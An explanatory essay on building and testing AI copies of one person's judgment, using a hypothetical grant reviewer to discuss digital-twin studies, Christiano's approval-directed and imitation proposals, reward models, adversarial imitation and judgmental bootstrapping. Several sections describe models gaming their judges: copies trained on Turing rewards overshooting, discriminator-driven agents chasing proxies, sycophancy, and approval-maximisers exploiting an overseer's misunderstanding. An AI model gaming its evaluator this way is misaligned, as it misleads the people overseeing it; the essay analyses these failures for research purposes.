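On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means missing by about 1.5 points. The hundreds of extra answers barely improved accuracy over 14 demographic facts, and the gain was not statistically significant. They did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too, but 0.197 is still low. Noise in people's answers is unlikely to be the main reason, because a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of 0.71 even if the answers had a reliability of only 0.5.

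Peng and colleagues use an example to show how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. In their example, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, missing each by one point. Twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5, which still misses each by one point but puts the two people in the right order. On the actual question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

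Which of the two measures matters more to Ruth's foundation depends on how it chooses proposals. If it funds the ten she would rate highest, the copy has to rank proposals correctly, but it doesn't matter if all its ratings are a point too high. If it funds every proposal she would rate above 55, a copy that consistently rates too high will waste money on proposals below her cutoff, even if it ranks them all correctly.

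What a correlation shows also depends on whether it is calculated within each person or across people. The latest copies by Park and colleagues reached 0.86 on personality, calculated within each person across five traits. As with ASPECT's profiles of employees, a typical person's profile already scores well on this measure, and copies given only demographic facts reached 0.73. For the older GPT-4o copies built from interviews, the correlation was 0.77 within people but only 0.48 across people. The correlation across people is the one that shows whether a copy distinguishes its owner from other people.

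### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five systematic differences between the twins and their owners. One, which the researchers call insufficient individuation, is that the twins were too similar to the unmodified model. Answers varied less among twins than among people for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers differed from their owners' answers by 25.2 per cent of the scale, but from those of a model given no information about the person by 17.5 per cent.

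The twins also relied on stereotypes. Answers from twins with the full record differed from those of twins with only demographic facts by just 13.2 per cent of the scale.

These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat. People's answers vary randomly from day to day, so a twin can be closer to another run of the same model than to its owner even if it has captured the owner's settled views. Forecasts should also vary less than what they forecast. If forecasts correlate with outcomes at only 0.2, the average squared error is smallest when the forecasts vary a fifth as much as the outcomes. A builder who makes twins more varied could therefore make them more lifelike as a group but less accurate individually.

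The third distortion is representation bias, meaning that twins were more accurate for some people than for others. They did better for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views. However, some people are harder to predict. When Park and colleagues compared political groups, the accuracy of their best copies differed by 5.2 percentage points between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups, and so did the participants' own consistency.

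The twins also gave opinions that the people they copied did not share. Their answers showed more trust in other people, more willingness to accept hiring by algorithm, and less concern that targeted advertising was intrusive. Peng and colleagues call these ideological biases. If Ruth is wary of proposals that use AI to diagnose patients, a copy biased like the twins would judge those proposals too favorably.

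Finally, the twins were too rational and too well informed. They knew facts about fees and surcharges that their owners got wrong, and irrelevant extra options did not sway them as they do people. In a new experiment, the twins did not share people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. They did show it strongly in a classic version of the experiment, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of that version. A copy can therefore reproduce a human weakness it learned from published descriptions without showing that weakness in new situations.

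### Why the two studies disagree

Park and colleagues' latest results are more encouraging. They compared their copies with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. Copies with only demographic facts agreed with the generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with their own person 61 per cent of the time. For copies with the interview and survey answers, the figures were 64 and 73 per cent, so these copies were closer to the person than to the generic simulation. Rich records also reduced most other distortions by about half, but did not reduce the copies' excessive rationality in the games.

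A better model is not the main explanation. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 raised accuracy on the survey by about four points for every kind of copy, including those with only demographic facts, so the advantage of a rich record hardly changed. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation with any set-up was 0.232.

The choice of questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers from other answers to the same survey and from interviews on related subjects. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects that the original 500 questions often did not cover. Park and colleagues' copies also did no better than demographic facts at predicting choices in the money games, which their records did not cover. Three of them founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after designing the study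 and collecting the data.

If this explanation is right, Ruth's copy should do best on proposals similar to those in her archive. The foundation should report the copy's accuracy separately for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of proposal.

### Twins that meet strangers

In a study of 710 people, Ye and colleagues tested a judgment that no questionnaire had asked about, namely how much someone would like a particular stranger. Unlike CogniPair, the study did not rely on people's ratings of their own twins.

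The researchers used recordings of video calls between strangers, each at least 25 minutes long, after which both people rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. They set aside 355 calls in which no person appeared in more than one. Each person's AI twin had a card with that person's age, sex, education and personality scores, plus three excerpts from their other calls. For each call, the two people's twins held four simulated conversations, called rehearsals, and rated each other after each one.

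The table shows how well different predictions correlated with how much the two real people liked each other on average.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Both people's questionnaires | 0.242 |
| Questionnaires and ratings from their other calls | 0.330 |
| The twins' rehearsals | 0.277 |
| The real call, rated by the same model | 0.321 |
| Another pair's rehearsals | −0.038 |
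| Another pair's real call | 0.090 |

When the same model rated both the rehearsals and the real call, the rehearsals predicted real liking almost as well as the call did. They also contained some information that the questionnaires and past ratings did not. But the simple statistical model based on past ratings still had the highest correlation.

The last two rows are swap controls. The researchers replaced one ingredient with the same ingredient from other people and checked whether the prediction got worse. When the model rated another pair's conversation, the correlation nearly vanished, so the prediction depended on what these two people, or their twins, said to each other. When the model instead had a stranger's card while rating the right conversation, most of the correlation remained. The rating step was therefore making little use of whose judgment it was supposed to reproduce. (The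 owner's card still influenced the rehearsal itself, because the twin spoke from it.)

### Swap controls for a reviewer

Ruth's foundation can use swap controls to measure individuation. It would ask several other reviewers to decide the same 100 held-out proposals and calculate

individuation = the copy's agreement with Ruth − the copy's average agreement with the other reviewers

If the copy matches Ruth's decisions on 75 proposals and the other reviewers' on an average of 71, its individuation is only four points. Most of its success comes from predicting how reviewers in general decide. The foundation could also use the same software to build a copy from a colleague's archive and test it on Ruth's decisions. If that copy matches 74 of them, Ruth's archive has added almost nothing to the first copy's accuracy.

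The foundation should again choose proposals that divided the reviewers. If Ruth and her colleagues agree on 90 of the 100, even a perfect copy of her would have an individuation of only ten points.

Research on whether AI can judge research proposals does not usually compare a model's choices with those of one particular person. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had language models choose between the proposals in 92 pairs, all about AI safety. The best model matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. These figures measure agreement with experts as a group. If a typical expert agrees with the labels 77 per cent of the time, a program that reproduced the labels perfectly would match that expert equally often without using any information about that expert, and would be wrong every time the expert disagreed with the labels.

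### Sounding like the owner and judging like the owner

Ye and colleagues also tried to make the twins talk more like their owners. They fine-tuned the model on the participants' speech and added a steering vector for each person, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity towards that person's way of talking. The two methods together did not improve the predictions in a first round, which the researchers had planned in detail beforehand. In a second, exploratory round, the methods lowered the correlation from 0.277 to 0.094.

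The methods damaged the conversation without clearly making the twins sound like the people they copied, so the results do not show that a convincing voice harms judgment. The fine-tuned twins repeated whole sentences in about 70 per cent of calls, compared with 6 per cent for the ordinary twins and none of the real calls. Adding a person's own steering vector did not improve predictions of how that person really spoke. The results are still a reason to test judgment again after any change to a copy's style.

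A stricter test assessed each person separately, using the 223 pairs in which one person had liked the other more than they were liked in return. Twins given only their owner's card identified the one who liked the other more in 53 to 54 per cent of these pairs, which is not clearly better than chance. The owners' ratings from their other calls, used without any twin, were right in 56 per cent. The twins' ratings correlated slightly better with their owner's rating than with the partner's, so they reflected a little of the owner's individual judgment, but too little to be of much use.

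The twins also rated too harshly, averaging about 4.4 where people averaged 6.0. When the researchers gave each twin its owner's average past rating, the twins' average rose to 5.7 and their errors nearly halved, but the twins were mostly copying the number. When the researchers gave them a stranger's average instead, the correlation with the owner's ratings fell to almost zero.

The owner's average measures how generous they are, not whom they like. Similarly, Ruth's copy could learn how often she rejects proposals without getting better at choosing which ones to reject.

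### Learning how impressions become decisions

The appraisal head is Ye and colleagues' attempt to improve the rating step. After a conversation, the twin answers seven questions, such as whether it felt liked, enjoyed the call or would talk to the partner again. A small statistical model then combines these answers with information about the owner:

predicted rating = *w*₀ + *w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*₇*a*₇ + the weighted questionnaire scores and past ratings

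Here *a*₁ to *a*₇ are the twin's answers and *w*₁ to *w*₇ are their weights. The researchers fitted all the weights to 574 real calls outside the test using ridge regression, which penalises large weights to make the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

In the 574 calls, when the model was tested on people whose data it had not used, adding the twin's answers raised the correlation with each person's own rating from 0.204 to 0.260, though the confidence interval for this gain just reached zero. On the 355 held-out pairs, the head predicted the pair's average liking from the rehearsals better than the questionnaires and past ratings did. But it correctly identified which person liked the other more in about 61 per cent of pairs with or without the twin's answers, so that part of its success came from what was already known about the owners.

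The head's main weakness is that it uses the same weights for everyone. Each person had only one to three past ratings, too few to fit separate weights, so the head learns how people in general turn an impression into a rating. Ruth has several hundred. Her copy could answer fixed questions about each proposal, such as whether the recruitment plan is realistic and the cost is justified. The foundation could then fit the weights on those answers to her own verdicts, as in policy capturing. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that this would work better than describing her past verdicts in the prompt, though nobody has tested it on a reviewer.

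### The same score for different reasons

A copy that matches a person's answers may reach them differently. Zhang and Ma (2026) therefore argue in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* that accuracy is not enough to treat a copy's answers as equivalent to the person's. Psychologists who compare two groups on a questionnaire check whether the same score means the same thing in both groups and whether the scores relate to other measures in the same way.

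On the judgment tasks in Twin-2K-500, twins based on six models were between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent accurate, close to what the collection's creators had reported. But most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce. The twins also lacked some common human biases. In one task, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk, even though not vaccinating is more dangerous, but for five of the models, between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of twins refused.

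Zhang and Ma then examined how answers to items on personality questionnaires relate to each other. Several items measure each trait, and an item's loading is how strongly it contributes to that trait. If the loadings differ between people and twins, equal scores for openness may reflect a love of art in one and a taste for abstract ideas in the other. On one questionnaire, no set of twins had the same loadings as the people, and more than half the items differed. On a second, fewer than half the items differed. More information about the person made the twins more accurate but did not remove these differences.

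If Ruth's foundation needs only correct verdicts, it can reasonably ignore how the copy reaches them as long as new proposals resemble the old ones. But suppose Ruth responds to the size of a study, while the copy responds to the applicant's record. If large studies in her archive nearly always come from experienced applicants, the two will agree on nearly all held-out proposals. The copy will then wrongly reject an excellent large study from a newcomer that Ruth would fund.

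To reveal the difference, the foundation would have to find or write proposals in which size and experience favor opposite decisions, and ask Ruth to decide them. More held-out choices of the same kind would not reveal it.

Zhang and Ma also found that a selection of the most relevant facts about a person predicted personality nearly as well as the full record. For Ruth, fifty well-chosen decisions might be more useful than ten years of email.

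### Noisy, scarce and outdated choices

Comparing a copy with recorded choices assumes that the record is a good standard, but Ruth's record has faults. Besides day-to-day noise, it includes verdicts that reflect circumstances unrelated to the proposal, as when the budget had run out or the panel's chair persuaded her to change her mind. In those cases, the copy would be marked wrong for making the decision she would have made on her own. The foundation should exclude any such cases it can identify before it sees the copy's verdicts.

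Retesting measures only some of this noise. Park and colleagues compared how consistently their participants answered questions two weeks apart with estimates of the same questions' reliability from surveys repeated every two years. Consistency was higher over two weeks on 108 of the 131 questions. They think participants may have partly remembered their first answers. A retest after two weeks could therefore make Ruth look more consistent than she is.

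The number of choices also limits what the foundation can conclude. If the copy matches 75 of 100 verdicts, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 66 to 83 per cent. If it matches 300 of 400, the range shrinks to about 71 to 79 per cent. A new reviewer with 30 past decisions would have too few to test a copy, let alone build one too.

Old choices raise a different problem, because Ruth may have changed her mind. A random sample from her ten years of reviews tests whether the copy matches her average judgment over that period. A better test is to build the copy from the first nine years and compare it with her verdicts in the tenth. Suppose it matches 78 per cent of a random sample but only 68 per cent of the latest year's verdicts. Either Ruth's judgment or the proposals have changed, and the foundation can find out which by asking her to review some of the older proposals again.

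Telling the copy today's date is unlikely to solve this. Zhang and Ma tested AI copies of people who had answered surveys at different times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Adding the date and news from the time to the prompt changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point for three of the models, even though the models usually recognised the period.

The most serious limit is that the record may lack the cases that matter most. Suppose 95 per cent of proposals are routine and the copy gets 90 per cent of those right, but it can only guess on the remaining 5 per cent, which include the largest and most unusual grants. Its overall accuracy would still be 88 per cent. The foundation could write 40 unusual proposals and ask Ruth to decide them before she sees what the copy recommends. Because no money or applicants would be at stake, the foundation should check her answers against her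 real decisions as such proposals arrive.

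## What this means for training AI on one person's values

So far, Ruth's foundation has used its judges to test a finished copy, but a builder can also use a judge to train one. If Ruth rates one of the copy's reviews highly, the builder can adjust the copy to write more reviews like it. Her mistakes as a judge then do more harm, because the copy learns to produce whatever she wrongly rewards.

This matters beyond grant reviewing because AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, have proposed systems that would base every decision on a model of one person.

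### Proposals that rely on a model of one person

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, described three such ideas in a series of blog posts. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* sets out a game in which a man, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur, do the same task, and a second AI system, Eva, guesses who produced each result. Arthur gets a reward only when Eva guesses wrong. It gets no reward for its effects on the outside world, so it has no incentive to find a drastic plan that Hugh would never carry out.

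Arthur may be unable to do the task as Hugh normally does it, so Hugh also adapts, completing the task in a way that Eva might attribute to Arthur. This works only if both can do the task in some common way, which would be impossible if, for example, the task were to move and Hugh could only walk while Arthur could only crawl.

That adjustment would defeat the purpose of copying Ruth. If the copy couldn't follow her arguments about trials that assign whole villages to a treatment, she would have to leave those arguments out of her reviews. Her reviews would then match the copy's because she had become more like the copy.

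*Approval directed agents* describes an AI, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything himself. Because Arthur predicts Hugh's evaluations rather than his behaviour, it can do things Hugh could not have thought of. Ruth, for example, might be unable to design a clever trial but able to recognise one. But Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so it rejects a plan too subtle for Hugh to appreciate. Christiano expects such a system to fail mildly. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur becomes careless, whereas a system with the wrong goal might work against him.

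The ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead rates waiting at a safe bridge 0.995 and driving onto one that collapses 0, waiting has the higher expected rating. Likewise, if a copy is trained only on which proposals Ruth funded, its training data doesn't show how much worse she thinks it is to fund a dangerous trial than to miss a useful one.

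Christiano's third idea is a person who answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, each of which can consult further copies. He calls it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and proposes it as a precise definition of someone's considered judgment. Ruth could ask one copy whether a proposal's statistics are sound and another whether its budget is realistic, and the first copy could ask a third about missing data. The definition assumes perfect copies, but a real copy would have to answer as Ruth would in a situation she has never been in. Her archive contains nothing about how she would divide up a question or how much she would trust a copy's answer.

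### How small errors add up

Suppose Ruth consults three copies, each of them consults three more, and each of those another three, which makes 39 copies. If each copy has a 98 per cent chance of giving the answer Ruth would have given, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 39 do so is 0.98³⁹, or about 45 per cent. With one more layer there are 120 copies, and the chance falls to 9 per cent.

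Some errors would not affect the final answer, and Ruth might notice others. The foundation could also run each copy three times and take the majority answer. If the errors were independent, this would reduce the error rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and all 39 answers would be right about 95 per cent of the time. But three runs of the same copy are likely to make the same mistakes. If the copy undervalues newcomers, all three runs will reject a newcomer whom Ruth would have funded.

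Errors can also build up from one generation of copies to the next. Christiano suggests that an approval-directed system could help oversee a more capable successor. Suppose Ruth funds proposals she rates above 55, and each new copy learns from the last one's verdicts. If each generation moves the threshold one point up or down at random, after ten generations it will typically be about three points off. If each generation is instead one point more lenient, the threshold will have fallen to 45. Each copy might pass a comparison with the one before it, so the foundation should compare every generation with Ruth herself.

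Researchers disagree about whether imitating a person is a safe way to build very capable AI. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute arguments that an advanced program trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. The essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* also proposes building AI by imitating one person, but doubts that this is safe by default with very large neural networks. It discusses AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that predicting someone can be harder than being them. Ruth only has to write one review, while a program trained to predict her must estimate how likely she was to write each of the many reviews she could have written. This may take abilities that Ruth lacks, so the program would resemble a brilliant actress playing Ruth more than Ruth herself.

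The essay concludes that such a program might behave differently from the person in situations its training didn't cover, but that this is an engineering problem researchers can probably solve. A blind test cannot settle whether the program behaves differently, because it rules out only differences the judges can detect in the cases they see.

### What a copy learns from its judge

To train a copy on Ruth's approval, a builder would show her many pairs of its reviews and ask which review in each pair is more like her. The builder would then fit a reward model, a program that gives each review a score *r* so as to predict her choices. In the usual version,

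probability that Ruth chooses A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Finally, the builder trains the copy to write reviews with high scores.

Suppose one review marks down an applicant from an unknown university, as Ruth usually does, and another is fair. Because of self-enhancement, Ruth says the fairer review is more like her 55 per cent of the time. The reward model scores the fairer review only 0.2 higher, but a copy trained purely to maximise the score will write the fairer version every time. A bias too small to notice in a test of 50 pairs can therefore determine how the copy behaves. AI researchers call the general problem sycophancy, the tendency of models to produce answers that people like to hear.

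Christiano recognised a related risk, that a system maximising Hugh's approval might find actions he rates highly only because he misunderstands them. Christiano proposes making the steps of Arthur's reasoning depend on Hugh's approval too, since Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his own mistakes. Christiano leaves open whether anyone can build an intelligent system that works this way throughout.

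Approval can mislead even without flattery. Shang and colleagues point out that someone may like short replies from an AI but write long, rambling emails. Training on that person's preferences would produce a copy that writes short emails. They add that training on preferences takes hundreds or thousands of comparisons from each person, and that a choice between two texts doesn't show which feature the person based it on. This is another reason to ask Ruth separately which review she would have written and which one she prefers.

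If Ruth's colleagues gave the ratings, the copy would learn her reputation. Those who believe she rejects every consortium would reward the copy for doing so. Some would also project their own views onto her and reward the copy for agreeing with them.

The builder could avoid both problems by rewarding the copy for matching Ruth's recorded verdicts. Ye and colleagues took a small step in this direction by training an appraisal head on people's real ratings. The copy would still learn Ruth's prejudices, because they are in the record. The foundation would also have to exclude her held-out choices from this training.

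### Training a copy against a discriminator

A program could also act as the blind judge. Ho and Ermon (2016) developed this method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* for programs that learn physical skills, such as controlling simulated bodies, from an expert's example. The simplest way to imitate an expert is to learn each decision separately, but this tends to require a lot of data because a small mistake puts the learner in a situation the expert never faced, where another mistake is more likely. For instance, if Ruth's copy gives in to a weak objection, it must then continue an argument that she would never have been in.

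Ho and Ermon's method trains two programs against each other. One is the copy, and the other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an action came from the expert. For Ruth, call the proposal *s*, the review *a*, the copy's way of choosing reviews π, and the discriminator's estimate *D*(*s*, *a*). In the notation of *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), with a term that encourages variety, the objective is

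min over π, max over *D*: E_Ruth[log *D*(*s*, *a*)] + E_π[log(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*))] − λ*H*(π)

E is the average over Ruth's reviews in the first term and over the copy's in the second. The discriminator's training raises the total, which is highest when *D* is near 1 for her reviews and near 0 for the copy's. The copy's training lowers the total by making its reviews harder to tell from hers. If the discriminator gives her reviews 0.9 and the copy's 0.1, the first two terms add up to −0.21. If it can only give every review 0.5, they add up to −1.39. *H* measures how varied the copy's choices are, and λ sets how much that variety counts. This term discourages the copy from always writing the same safe review. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) explains that, apart from the variety term, the copy's training minimises a standard measure of the difference between the copy's behaviour and the expert's.

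What the copy learns depends on what the discriminator can detect. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that the best possible discriminator bases its estimate on

log(probability that the expert does this ÷ probability that the copy does this)

Suppose Ruth funds 40 per cent of consortium proposals and the copy funds 10 per cent. The value is log(0.4 ÷ 0.1) = 1.39 for a decision to fund and log(0.6 ÷ 0.9) = −0.41 for a rejection, so the copy scores higher by funding consortia. Once it funds 40 per cent of them, both values are zero. But if the discriminator receives only the verdicts, the copy could fund the wrong 40 per cent without being corrected. To correct it, the discriminator must also receive the proposals and be able to recognise which features matter to Ruth.

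A discriminator that is given only the prose would never correct the verdicts. Ho and Ermon make the point more generally. Earlier methods that considered only a narrow range of explanations for an expert's behaviour can fail to reproduce the expert if the true explanation lies outside that range. Ho and Ermon also warn against matching a small sample exactly, because the learner would then avoid anything the sample happens not to contain. With only a few hundred reviews, a very powerful discriminator might memorise Ruth's and treat any new argument as a sign that the copy wrote the review.

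*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's posts, gives an example from a video game. A human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI player hasn't learned to do. The discriminator learns to classify any player that collects a star as human, so the AI pursues stars and scores few points, although it could have scored as many as the human. Similarly, a discriminator might learn that Ruth opens with the weakest point, and the copy might focus on finding a weak point to open with instead of deciding whether the proposal deserves money.

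### Copies trained to pass a blind test

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used a large language model as the judge while training a much smaller one to imitate people chatting with AI assistants or posting on Reddit. The judge saw some of a person's earlier messages, the person's real reply and the copy's reply, and scored from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the copy's reply was the real one. The copy's reward was

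reward = (the smaller of the score and 5, minus 1) ÷ 6

In early experiments, the copy learned to write replies that the judge rated more convincing than the real ones, so Wang and colleagues gave no extra reward for scores above 5.

They then asked 360 people recruited online to pick the real reply. In the chats, these people picked the copy's reply 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a copy trained to match the content of the real replies. On Reddit, the figures were 50 and 52 per cent. The 57 per cent is significantly above half, so the copy seems to have overshot despite the limit on its reward.

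The copy trained on the judge's scores matched the content of the real replies about as well as the one trained to match it, but neither came close. For one version of the copy, the similarity score was below 5 out of 100 in both settings. Wang and colleagues argue that someone could say many different things at the same point in a conversation, so a good copy need not say what the person happened to say. That defence is reasonable for casual chat but poor for grant reviews, where Ruth either funds a proposal or rejects it. A copy given only a short summary of a person's traits was about as convincing as one given the person's messages, but the summary helped less with content, so passing the test and giving the person's own answer required different information.

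Wang and colleagues warn that a copy may learn to exploit its judge's blind spots, so they tested it with people and with a language model from another company. Ruth's foundation should likewise keep at least one group of colleagues whose opinions never influence the training.

A judge can teach a model more than style if it can recognise good answers. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a language model was trained to pass for a stronger model on questions with checkable answers. The judge never labelled an answer correct or incorrect, but the model got better at answering. Wrong answers presumably helped the judge recognise the weaker model, so answering correctly helped it pass. The study used only one student model and 1,000 training questions in each subject, and it trained the student but not the judge. Training Ruth's copy this way would require a judge that can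 recognise a verdict she wouldn't give, and a builder with such a judge would already have a good model of her decisions.

### A model that outperformed the person

Even a builder who could copy Ruth perfectly might not want to. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic, seeing only their scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The patients' diagnoses were known, but Goldberg didn't use them when he fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, as in policy capturing.

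Goldberg then compared the formulas and the psychologists with the actual diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When he fitted the formulas to only about 86 patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists in 72 per cent of comparisons.

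The formulas did better because they were consistent. Tired or distracted psychologists may rate the same profile differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. Goldberg expresses this with two equations:

psychologist's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

formula's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ

*R*ₑ is how well the best possible formula of this kind predicts the diagnosis (0.46 on average), and *G* is how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with that best one (0.68). *R*ₛ is how well the psychologist's formula predicts the psychologist's own ratings (0.77). *C* shows whether the psychologist noticed anything useful that the best formula missed (0.08). The accuracy of the psychologist's formula is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Multiplying by 0.77 reduces the psychologist's own accuracy to 0.24, and the extra insight adds back about 0.05. The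 psychologists knew something that their formulas left out, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from this knowledge.

The advantage was small, and it disappeared when Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The average judgment correlated with the diagnosis at 0.35, and the formula based on it at 0.33. Later research supports the main result. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies and found that models of judges were generally more accurate than the judges, with no clear difference between experts and novices. Exceptions included a study of 40 family doctors, in which the models did slightly worse than the doctors at deciding when to prescribe an antidepressant.

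A formula removes inconsistency but keeps mistaken beliefs. If Ruth usually marks down unknown universities, a formula fitted to her verdicts will too, even on days when she would have made an exception.

### Which judgment to copy

The foundation must therefore decide which version of Ruth's judgment it wants. Her actual judgment is what she decides on a given day, including the effects of tiredness. Her noise-free judgment is her settled leaning on each proposal. Her reflective judgment is what she would decide if she knew the relevant facts and thought carefully.

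The choice between actual and noise-free judgment is easier than it looks, because nobody can predict noise. In the earlier example, a copy that always followed Ruth's settled leaning would match 89 per cent of her verdicts. A copy that departed from it at random as often as she does would match only 80 per cent. But a discriminator that saw many verdicts on similar proposals would judge the inconsistent copy to be more like Ruth, because its verdicts vary as hers do. Training a copy to pass a blind test could therefore make it worse at predicting her decisions, while training on her recorded verdicts would favour the consistent copy.

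Reflective judgment raises a harder problem, because it may differ from her settled leaning. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 American federal judges. The experiment used an appeal in a war crimes case and varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy, which is legally irrelevant, influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which applied precedent correctly. Sympathy would also sway a faithful copy of a typical judge in that experiment. Someone who wants the law applied might prefer GPT-4o, but it wasn't imitating any of the judges, so its better answers don't show what a particular judge would conclude on reflection.

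Christiano aims for reflective judgment in his proposals. Under *abstract approval-direction*, the system chooses the action its operator would consider good "upon reflection". But he worries that someone who thought about a question for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced they were living in a simulation. So he prefers to ask what a person would say after a few hours at their desk in normal conditions, which is closer to real life and easier to predict.

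Limiting reflection to a few hours also makes the target testable. The foundation could ask Ruth to reconsider 40 old proposals, spending an afternoon on each, with the university's name removed and a colleague's best objection attached. If she reversed ten verdicts, a copy of her reflective judgment should reverse most of the same ten and few others. Without this test, a builder could excuse any disagreement with her record by claiming that she would have agreed with the copy on reflection.

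### Ruth's authority over her own values

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* makes a strong case for giving the person copied the final say. It rejects the idea of general human values that an AI could learn, and recommends aligning each system with one individual. It argues that "You are the source and definition of your own values", and that those values couldn't exist without you. On this view, if that person sincerely says the copy has their values wrong, no higher authority can correct them.

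This is persuasive about what Ruth should value, but it doesn't show that she describes her decisions accurately. People have the right to choose what they eat and can still be wrong about what they ate last week. Ruth's files can disprove "I never hold an unknown university against an applicant", but not "I don't want to hold it against anyone", because that is a commitment. The essay's plan fits this distinction, since it would build the AI by observing the person's behaviour, and even their brain activity, instead of relying on their description of themselves.

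When Ruth disowns one of the copy's verdicts, the foundation should therefore find out what she means. If she means that she would have decided differently, it can check her record or give her a similar case. If she agrees that she would have decided that way but no longer wants to, the foundation can change what it asks the copy to do, but it should then no longer describe the copy as a model of how she decided in the past.

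Her authority is also weaker if the copy's review has swayed her, so she should answer before reading it and again after hearing the best case against it. Her authority covers only her own values. Her opinion does not determine whether a trial's statistics are sound, and she cannot require the foundation to treat applicants unfairly just because she would have done so.

### People who have died, lost capacity or changed their minds

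If Ruth died, the foundation could still test the copy on held-out verdicts and show its reviews to her colleagues, but it could no longer obtain her approval. If researchers invented a new type of trial five years later, the copy could still review it, but nobody could ask Ruth whether she agreed. She could prepare for this by leaving instructions about which decisions the copy may make, for how long, and who may switch it off. These instructions would carry her authority, as a patient's advance directive does.

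Doctors already face this problem when relatives predict what a patient who has lost the capacity to decide would want. It is harder still when the patient can express wishes. Someone with dementia may seem content with a life they once said they would refuse. A copy built from their earlier writing would reproduce the earlier wish, perhaps very accurately, but that would not show which wish should count. Families and doctors have to decide this before they consult the copy.

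People who change their minds can at least be asked again. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* expects a copy made once to drift from the original, so it would have to keep studying the person to stay faithful. Christiano's approval-directed system is meant to follow its overseer as the overseer learns, which he regards as an advantage. But the copy would also pick up changes for the worse, such as growing impatience. The foundation could have Ruth decide 20 new proposals every three months without seeing the copy's reviews, and ask her to explain any change of policy before updating the copy.

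If Ruth reads the copy's reviews every day, she may start to decide as it does, and the two would agree more often even though the copy had not improved. To detect this, the foundation could withhold the copy's reviews of some kinds of proposal from her. It should also keep the first version of the copy unchanged. If her new verdicts move closer to that version's mainly on the kinds of proposal whose reviews she has read, the copy has probably influenced her.
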